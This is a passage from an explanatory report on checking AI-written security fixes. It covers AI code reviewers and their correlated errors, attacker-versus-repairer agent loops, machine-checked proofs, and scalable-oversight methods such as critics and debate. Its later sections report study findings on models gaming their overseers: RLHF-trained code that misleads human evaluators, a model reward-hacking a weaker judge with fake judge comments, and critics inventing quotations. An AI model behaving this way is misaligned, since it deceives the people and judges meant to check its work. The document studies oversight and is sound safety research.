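Under this plan, nobody reads the 70 bounds checks, so nobody would notice if their error rate rose to 15 per cent. Reading one in ten at random would take three and a half hours a week and eventually reveal such a change. An attacker might also disguise a malicious change as a routine repair, so the rules need to cover who sent the fix as well as what it changes.

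### Waiting for review or releasing now

A flaw stays open while its fix waits for review, and the danger depends greatly on whether attackers know about it. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Anthropic's security team reported that Claude Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Yet most flaws are never attacked. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and knows of attacks on only two.

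Suppose a project can release a machine fix now or wait *d* weeks for someone to review it. Let *p* be the chance each week that someone attacks the open flaw, and *A* the loss if they do. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, waiting is the better choice when

*e* × *h* × *L* > *p* × *d* × *A*

If 20 per cent of AI fixes are wrong, about the rate Team Atlanta found for its best agent, and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of those, review stops 14 wrong fixes in every 100 fixes. If a wrong fix and an attack would do equal damage, waiting for review makes sense as long as *p* × *d*, the weekly chance of attack times the weeks of delay, is below 0.14. The project can wait up to 14 weeks if nobody else knows about the flaw and the weekly chance of attack is 1 per cent, but only about five days if the flaw is public and the chance is 20 per cent.

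Secrecy is becoming less reliable, so the 14 weeks may be optimistic. By September Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people had found many of them independently. Attackers can run the same searches. Valsorda thinks they probably have the same triage problem as defenders, since they also have to work out which of a model's findings are useful. This would slow them down, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

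The formula also treats every wrong fix as equally bad, but Mierczuk and colleagues found that many wrong fixes block some of the routes to a flaw. If attacks have already begun, such a partial fix is often better than nothing, and the project can release it and keep reviewing. Releasing a partial fix is riskier when the flaw is still secret, because attackers study new releases.

In a long queue, reviewing one fix also delays all the others. An afternoon spent reviewing the fix for a secret flaw that could safely wait three months may push the fix for a public one past its five-day limit. A project should move a fix up the queue as soon as the flaw it repairs becomes public, even ahead of fixes where a mistake would do more harm.

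## Whether AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs can take over

A project whose reviewers can't read every fix could automate some of the checking. An AI reviewer reads a fix for a few cents, so it could check every one. An AI attacker can try to break the fix, and a mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test.

### What three Claude models let through

In November, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong changes. It used 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to a stricter set of tests and a later recheck of the labels.

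Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the original bug report and the whole codebase, and they could run commands and write their own tests. They had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort | Correct changes rejected at high effort | Cost of a high-effort review |
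|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | 1 cent |

All 810 reviews together cost about $33, as much as 20 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and they are useful for that price. The stricter tests reject about 17 per cent of the Django changes that pass the ordinary ones. At that rate, a high-effort Opus review would cut the share of accepted changes that are wrong from 16.7 to 8.8 per cent. But a project that relied on that review alone would still accept nearly half of the wrong changes it received.

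In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model described the defect that made the change wrong. Haiku at high effort did this for 16 of the 28 wrong changes it accepted. A person who read its comments as well as its verdicts might have caught those 16, which is a good argument for using AI reviewers to assist people. It is unclear how much reading this would take, because Shen and colleagues didn't count the concerns that the models raised about correct changes.

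The results may not apply to security fixes, because the study used ordinary bugs and the prompt told reviewers to treat security remarks as feedback, not as grounds for rejection. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes an AI tool that reviews code before it ships.

The labels are also open to dispute, because the stricter tests are based on the official fix and may check for things the bug report doesn't require. An AI model judged that this may be the case for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Of the other 23, Opus at high effort accepted eight (35 per cent) and Haiku accepted 11 (48 per cent). More effort still seemed to help, but 23 changes are too few to be sure.

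Opus may have accepted some wrong changes because they resembled official fixes it remembered. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced two thirds of the lines changed in the fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the reports. At high effort, it accepted 57 per cent of the wrong changes when it could recall the whole fix, but 31 per cent when it could recall only part. This weakness might matter less for new vulnerabilities, which have no published fix to remember.

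AI reviewers can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models more likely to criticise correct code. A project that rewrote its prompt to catch more errors would therefore also need to count the good fixes its reviewer rejected.

### What a second AI reviewer adds

Monperrus's remedy of requiring several AI reviewers to agree helps less when they miss the same errors. If one reviewer misses a share *m*₁ of wrong fixes and another misses *m*₂, the share that gets past both is

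*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent would then let only 1 per cent through together. With a correlation of 0.4, they would let through 4.6 per cent.

The Django experiment allows the same calculation with real reviewers. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed the same 13 or so changes (26 × 28 ÷ 55). Both missed the same 21, and the correlation between their misses was 0.57. Adding Haiku's verdicts to Opus's would have caught five more wrong changes, compared with about 13 if their misses were unrelated.

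Two models can miss the same error because they learned from similar data, or because the error is hard for anyone to see. The disputed labels may also inflate the figure, since two reviewers who rightly accept the same change would both count as wrong.

A second AI reviewer may help more if it comes from a different company than the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two separate Claude reviews found 64 of the errors between them (43 per cent), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (57 per cent). Two reviewers with the same hit rates as these, but whose misses were unrelated, would have found about 96.

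The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also compared several runs of each pairing, and these results were among the best for both pairings. The records of the Claude reviews omit the model's raw output, so nobody can fully check them.

Larger studies have found that models from different companies share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

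Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers corrected for this. The basic form of their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 82 per cent. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91 per cent, their agreement exceeds chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

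More capable models scored higher on this measure. Goel and colleagues also found that models grading one another's answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. If this applies to code, a strong model reviewing a fix will be most lenient towards the errors of an equally strong model.

Newer results support the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The average error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Mixing strong and weaker models gave more independent evidence but didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

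Correlation also limits what a large panel can achieve. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, treats *n* judges with an average correlation *ρ* as equivalent to

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Its 21 judges had a correlation of 0.36, so they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes on three language tasks, and that the best single model roughly matched or beat the panel each time. None of these figures comes from reviewing security fixes, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

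Partial independence can still be valuable. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million test inputs. The average version failed on 387 inputs. When three versions voted, the average fell to 131, though three versions with unrelated errors would have averaged less than one failure. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

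A model can also catch some of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of their own code that a solver had proved vulnerable. They flagged 70. All 89 were vulnerable, so this doesn't show how often the models would flag sound code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the deeper problem is a lack of outside evidence. An AI reviewer that has only the code can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but not whether it does what its owner wanted. Adding more reviewers doesn't supply that evidence, but running the program against a new attack supplies some of it.

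### Attacking the fix

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, published in October, describe a system in which one AI agent repairs a program and another keeps attacking it:

1. The attacking agent reads a description of the vulnerability and writes an exploit that works on the original program.
2. The repairing agent changes the code until that exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability in the repaired program.
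4. If it succeeds, the repairing agent has to block the new exploit too. The agents repeat this for up to four rounds.
5. The system replays all the exploits it has collected and tests whether the repair broke anything that used to work.

A separate program, rather than either agent, decides whether an attack succeeded. It runs each exploit and records that the exploit worked, that the repaired program blocked it, or that the result was inconclusive. A timeout or failed build counts as inconclusive, so a broken test can't be counted as a successful repair. The system also stops the repairing agent from editing the exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the program.

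The researchers tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for both agents. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a fix that had already blocked the first exploit. Later fixes were no safer, as the attacking agent succeeded in 37 per cent of second rounds and about half of the third and fourth, although few runs got that far.

To score the finished fixes, the researchers used other exploits, which people had written and the agents never saw.

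| Measure | One repair attempt | Repair with repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks blocked, of those the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Unseen attacks blocked, of those the official fix misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

The percentages are averages across vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability without an accepted fix scores zero. The second row covers the 40 vulnerabilities whose official fix had a known gap.

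One of those gaps was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could name a file so that the library wrote it outside the intended folder. The maintainers' 2016 fix checked that the file's full path began with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name started with the intended folder's name. The maintainers didn't close this gap until 2025. An attacker looking for a way round the check might have found it, but testing the fix against the original attack wouldn't have.

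A fix may still be wrong when the attacking agent finds nothing. Only 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities ended with a fix that blocked every unseen attack in the first row's set. The attacking agent had limited time. It may also have shared the repairing agent's blind spots, because Iranmanesh and colleagues tested four models but always used the same one in both roles. The models' training data may have included these public vulnerabilities.

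The search is also narrow. In the parser example, an attacking agent would look for files that still make the program hang. The iteration limit prevents every hang, so the agent would find none and the wrong fix would pass. Only a regression test with a very long comment would expose the error.

People also reviewed each fix that passed the automatic checks, looking for changed functions, weakened security code and tampering with tests. They rejected one fix out of 99 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 out of 92 with GPT-5.6-luna. A project that skipped this review would have accepted many more bad fixes with GPT-5.6-luna than with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it might not have known in advance how much its model's fixes needed review.

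### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can show that a property holds for every input, which no amount of attacking the program can do. A specification states the property in a formal language, and the proof is a series of logical steps showing that the program has it. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. An AI system can write the proof, and nobody has to trust that system or read the proof, because a proof with a mistake should fail the check.

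Somebody still has to decide what to prove. The bug in the parser was that it could run forever, so a natural specification would be

∀*file*. skip_comment(*file*) stops

The iteration limit satisfies this. The counter rises by one on each pass and the loop ends when it reaches 10,000, so the function stops on every possible file. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and the fix would still be wrong, because stopping was only part of what the parser had to do. A better specification has two rules:

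- If the rest of the file contains a closing mark, the function stops just after the first one.
- If it doesn't, the function rejects the file as malformed.

Nobody could prove that the iteration limit meets these rules, because it violates the first one when a valid comment is 12,000 characters long. The repaired exit condition does meet them. A reviewer with this specification no longer has to think of the long comment or read the loop. But whoever wrote the first rule had to know that the format sets no maximum length, which a human reviewer of the fix would also have needed to know.

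A real specification can leave a similar gap. Lean (2026), a presentation on the proof system and programming language of that name, describes an AI system that converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is, in essence,

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

for all data that fits within the output limit. This guarantees that users get their files back. It doesn't cover compressed files that came from anywhere else, and an attacker would send exactly that kind of file. It doesn't even require the compressed version to be smaller.

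*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib in April found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs rely on when they run, which the proofs assumed was correct.

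The kernel can also have bugs. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It worked only because of a bug in Lean's kernel. Someone else then used the bug to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

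Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus short proof of that theorem as checked. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof is 13 million lines long, which is too long for a person to review, so people have to rely on the checker. Projects can reduce the risk by running the same proof through several independently written proof-checking kernels, which exist for Lean. A bug in a small kernel also seems much less likely than a gap in the specification to let a bad fix through by accident, although an AI system searching hard for any accepted proof might find such a bug.

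### How much code proofs can reach

Some security properties, such as never writing outside the memory set aside for the data, are the same for nearly every program, so projects don't need to write a new specification for them. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a repair method built on ESBMC, a tool that searches a program's possible executions for violations of such properties. When ESBMC finds one, it reports the line and the type of error, and a language model uses the report to write a fix. ESBMC then checks the repaired program.

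Tools of this kind often follow loops only up to a set number of passes, so a clean result may not cover longer runs. They also can't check whether the program still works as intended, so a fix that rejected every file would still pass. A check for memory errors alone would probably miss most of the wrong fixes Team Atlanta found that broke normal behaviour, but it could catch many of those whose guards were too weak.

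Other properties are specific to one project. An attempt to prove that no counter value repeats would fail on the cipher fix that reused its counter, but only someone who knew that the values must not repeat would ask for that proof. For a permission fix, a proof could confirm that the code follows the maintainer's policy on every path, including those a table of tests might miss.

The zlib proof covers the new version in Lean, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the C version. To use a proof, a maintainer who needs to repair a C library this week would have to prove properties of the existing code or replace it, and a replacement would need its own review. Proofs are therefore most practical now for standard memory errors and small, self-contained functions such as parsers, and least practical for large systems whose behaviour depends on many other programs.

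### The work left for a person

The three methods cover different parts of what a reviewer has to establish.

| The reviewer's task | AI reviewer | Repeated attacks | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the flaw is gone on every path | Catches some incomplete fixes | Finds other ways to exploit the flaw, but can't show that none remain | Settles it for the code and property that the proof covers |
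| Show that nothing new is exploitable | Might notice a new flaw | Does little, because the search targets the old flaw | Settles it only for the properties specified |
| Show that intended behaviour survives | Compares the fix with whatever documents it has | Relies on the regression tests | Settles it if the specification describes the behaviour |
| What a person still does | Decides which concerns matter and supplies unwritten requirements | Checks behaviour and decides what counts as an attack | Approves the specification and the assumptions behind it |

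Combining AI reviewers with automated checks should be stronger than using several AI reviewers alone, because an exploit that runs is evidence regardless of how the reviewers rate the fix. Someone then has to make sure that the checks work. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a healthcare platform that AI agents wrote and reviewed for an operator with no software training. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 90 out of 100 checks had passed and the other ten had never run, the report would have shown a pass rate of 100 per cent.

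The operator learned to test the checks by deliberately recreating a failure and confirming that the check caught it. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that adding AI reviewers shifted part of the oversight problem to judging what those reviewers had actually observed. Their account covers one platform and one operator, but testing the checks also makes sense for security fixes. A new exploit test should succeed against the unrepaired program before anyone trusts its failure against the repaired one.

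Judging a specification or a set of checks can take as much expertise as judging a fix, but a project can reuse the specification or checks. Suppose an expert needs eight hours to write and approve the rules for the parser's comments, and two hours to review one fix to that function by hand. If AI systems write the proofs, the specification will have saved about eight hours of review by the fourth fix, and later fixes will take almost none of the expert's time until the file format changes. For code that a project repairs once in ten years, reviewing the fix by hand will usually be quicker.

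## What happens when weaker judges assess stronger systems

Most fixes come without a formal specification, and maintainers have to approve some that are too hard for them to judge alone. An AI assistant might help them judge these fixes well. Researchers test this kind of help with sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task that an AI model does better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The weaker group does the task with the model's help, and researchers compare its answers with the experts'. In an early trial by Bowman and colleagues, people using a model answered general-knowledge and reading questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

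An experiment on security fixes might use maintainers who know little cryptography as the weaker group and cryptographers to supply the right verdicts, but nobody seems to have published one. The evidence comes from ordinary code, maths, logic puzzles and factual questions, often with a small AI model in place of the weaker group because it costs less than people.

### A critic for people who review code

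In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out faults in Python code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors hid subtle bugs in the code, explained each one as a code reviewer would, and ranked several critiques of the altered program (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT learned to write critiques that people would rank highly.

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. Working alone, they could run the code and typically spent 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, rather than planted ones, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes didn't know the library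 involved.

In one example that closely resembles a security fix, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's path started with the folder's path. CriticGPT objected that an attacker could get around this check by using a folder with a similar name. The incomplete plexus-utils fix had the same gap.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and included fewer invented ones, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. So the contractors helped mostly by removing false claims, which takes less skill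 than finding bugs.

The critic could also help people find problems in work that had already passed review. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly to non-coding tasks, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic objected to an answer, a contractor who read the objection found a serious problem 24 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique. The first group included only answers the critic had objected to, so the comparison doesn't show how much its explanations helped.

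CriticGPT worked on short programs and couldn't search a larger codebase. Its successor can search one and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that by October 2025 this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those comments were followed by a change to the code in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for comments on human-written changes.

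These figures show that the comments are often useful, but not how many errors the reviewer missed. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computation in a separate test on known bugs, its detection rate fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it probably left out those hardest for people to see.

OpenAI deliberately made this reviewer quiet, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. It wants comments for which the following value is as high as possible:

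*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the loss it would prevent, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the harm done by a false alarm. A comment is worth making when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*)

Suppose checking a reviewer's comment costs $50 and a false alarm does another $50 of harm. If missing the bug would cost $200, the comment is worth making only if it is at least 40 per cent likely to be right. If missing a flaw in a security fix would cost $10,000, a 1 per cent chance is enough. A reviewer tuned for everyday code would therefore stay silent about many doubts that someone checking a security fix should hear.

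Reviewers would soon stop reading comments if 99 in 100 were false. But when an objection comes with an exploit, a program can run the exploit and discard the objection if the exploit fails. That makes *V* and *F* very small, so the critic can raise every objection it finds, even unlikely ones. A person still has to check objections about who should have access or what a customer relies on.

### Code that a small model can check

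A project can also help a weak reviewer by making its code easier to judge. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, July 2026) tested this with Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model. The model searched for 11 planted flaws in a Python program of about 500 lines. None of the flaws made the program fail its tests.

Winninger prepared two versions of the program that behaved the same way. One followed ordinary conventions, and the other followed strict ones, which automatic tools enforced where they could. For example, a value's type could state that it must lie between 0 and 1, some data couldn't change after it was created, and each module began with the rules its code had to follow. In some runs the model also had a tool that displayed a function's documentation without the rest of the file.

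| Version of the program | Flaws found without the tool | Flaws found with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conventions | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Strict conventions | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The model read one function at a time, several times over, and checked one thing on each reading, such as whether the code matched its name and description. Three of the flaws broke rules that applied to the whole program. The model found none of these in the ordinary version without the tool, and all three in the strict version. The ordinary version had the same rules, but in a separate document, so the conventions seem to have helped mainly by putting information where the reviewer needed it. They may not have helped with flaws that the model lacked the skill to understand.

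The experiment is much too small to establish the size of the effect. With an earlier prompt, the model found four of eight flaws in the strict version with the tool and five of eight in the ordinary version, so the conventions appeared to make detection slightly worse. The strict version also led to some false alarms, and without the tool about one warning in nine was wrong.

Still, the idea suits some security fixes well. If Wireshark gave a packet's declared length and its verified length different types, a type checker could reject many fixes that mixed them up, and a reviewer who had never worked on Wireshark could see the difference. A comment beside the cipher's counter could warn that its value must never repeat. But someone who knows these rules has to write them down first, and converting a large C program to strict conventions would create many more changes to review.

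### When debate helps a weaker judge

Early debate experiments gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters had read and could quote from. AI judges got 76 per cent right after a debate, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges got 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent.

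This result was encouraging, but the judges were at a disadvantage because they hadn't seen the story, not because they couldn't understand it. Later that year, Google DeepMind's *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* also tested maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On those, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Both kinds of gap occur when maintainers review fixes. If a maintainer lacks information because they have never opened the file that calls the parser, a critic can supply it by quoting the relevant line. But quoting the program won't help a maintainer who has read all the cipher code and lacks the knowledge to see why a repeated counter is dangerous.

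*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the best test of the harder case. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem and answer, judged whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the solver also argued for its answer. In the debate, a second copy of the stronger model examined the answer and said whether it agreed.

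The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
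| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Replacing the critic with a second adviser who also argued for an answer didn't produce the same gain in the two code pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested.

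They found that pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge became less careful. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined, the judge had checked the answer for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a project could test both conditions on its own fixes before relying on a critic.

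The judge would have much less need to be careful if the critic's evidence could be tested automatically. On the programming problems, a critic could offer an input that made the program give a wrong answer. For a security fix, a machine can try such an input, so even an inattentive reviewer would learn that the fix fails. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further argument added almost nothing. One critique and one test run may therefore be enough for many objections.

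Some judges may do better when AI systems cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with this method than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The comparison used only one pair of models. Cooperation is risky for security fixes because two models that miss the same flaw can agree on a bad fix, leaving the reviewer no disagreement to examine.

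Most of these judges were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

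Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which isn't a significant change. Even with debate, accuracy was far too low for approving security fixes, since guessing would be right half the time. Groups that used weighted votes did better, going from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of similar AI judges discuss their answers. When outnumbered, a judge was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. If AI reviewers of a fix behave this way, a project should record each reviewer's objections before they confer.

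Maintainers have a large advantage over these participants because they can often test the program to find out which debater is right, while someone reading a debate about the history of supersonic aircraft has to decide which account sounds right.

### Training that makes errors persuasive

An assistant can also make a judge worse. Companies often train models on human approval, which a model can earn by being right or by seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the output.

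Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether the model's code solved a programming problem, and they could write and run tests. They accepted 29.6 per cent of the wrong programs the model wrote before its training and 47.9 per cent of those it wrote afterwards, although the model had hardly got any better at solving the problems. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the training, so they hadn't become less diligent.

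Wen and colleagues trained the model with an automatic substitute for human approval. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. It learned to write wrong programs that passed every test the students thought of. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made the students rely more on their tests.

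Projects check security fixes in a worryingly similar way. If a company rewarded a model for stopping the proof of concept and passing the existing tests, the iteration limit from the parser example would earn the full reward. Length can also make such fixes harder to judge. Wang and colleagues show in their paper on coding tools that agents' patches on a standard benchmark are consistently longer than those people wrote for the same problems.

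When the researchers in the experiment rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, it solved more problems, and its incorrect programs misled evaluators much less often. Stricter checks during training could therefore help reviewers who never see those checks.

Researchers disagree about how often normal training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious faults they found by examining the code behind the experiment. Wen's team had also tested questions about long stories, but the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The model that assigned rewards didn't see the stories at all. With a newer model, the full stories and other changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

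The criticism weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training or the tests with people. The students did accept more wrong programs when those programs passed simple tests and were hard to read. It is less certain that well-run training would produce so many programs like that.

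A newer experiment, with an AI judge, gives better evidence that training can have this effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. The model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training it was doing this in about 90 per cent of its answers. The judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while their accuracy fell.

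The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected an answer. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the rewards came from the true answers. The critic mainly helped by keeping accuracy from collapsing as training continued.

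Kenton and colleagues also limited the critic to 150 words or fewer per critique, because without a limit it won almost every debate by writing at length. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and put its claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

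Many of these tricks would be easier to expose in a review of a security fix, because a program can check whether a quoted line is in the source code and whether a claimed exploit works. The tricks would be more dangerous in arguments about unwritten requirements, such as whether any customer relies on an odd behaviour that the fix removes. A critic could invent such a customer, or the fix's defender could deny that one exists, and running the code wouldn't show whether the customer exists.

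### How the capability gap affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how oversight changes as the gap between the judge and the system grows. They treat it as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past the guard. Each has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players use. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard wins with probability

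1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

The guard wins half the time against an equally rated opponent, 24 per cent of the time against one rated 200 points higher, and 9 per cent of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues link them to an AI system's general ability, which they measure with ratings based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. In their model, a very weak system can't play the game at all, so small improvements in general ability don't help it. As general ability increases further, skill rises in a straight line until the system plays about as well as anyone can, then levels off.

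The slope of that line can differ between the two roles. Suppose a guard and an opponent start level and both gain 200 points of general ability. If each point adds 0.2 to the guard's skill and 0.8 to the opponent's, the opponent moves 120 points ahead and the guard's chance of winning drops from 50 to 33 per cent. Oversight gets worse even though both gained the same general ability, and it would improve if the slopes were reversed.

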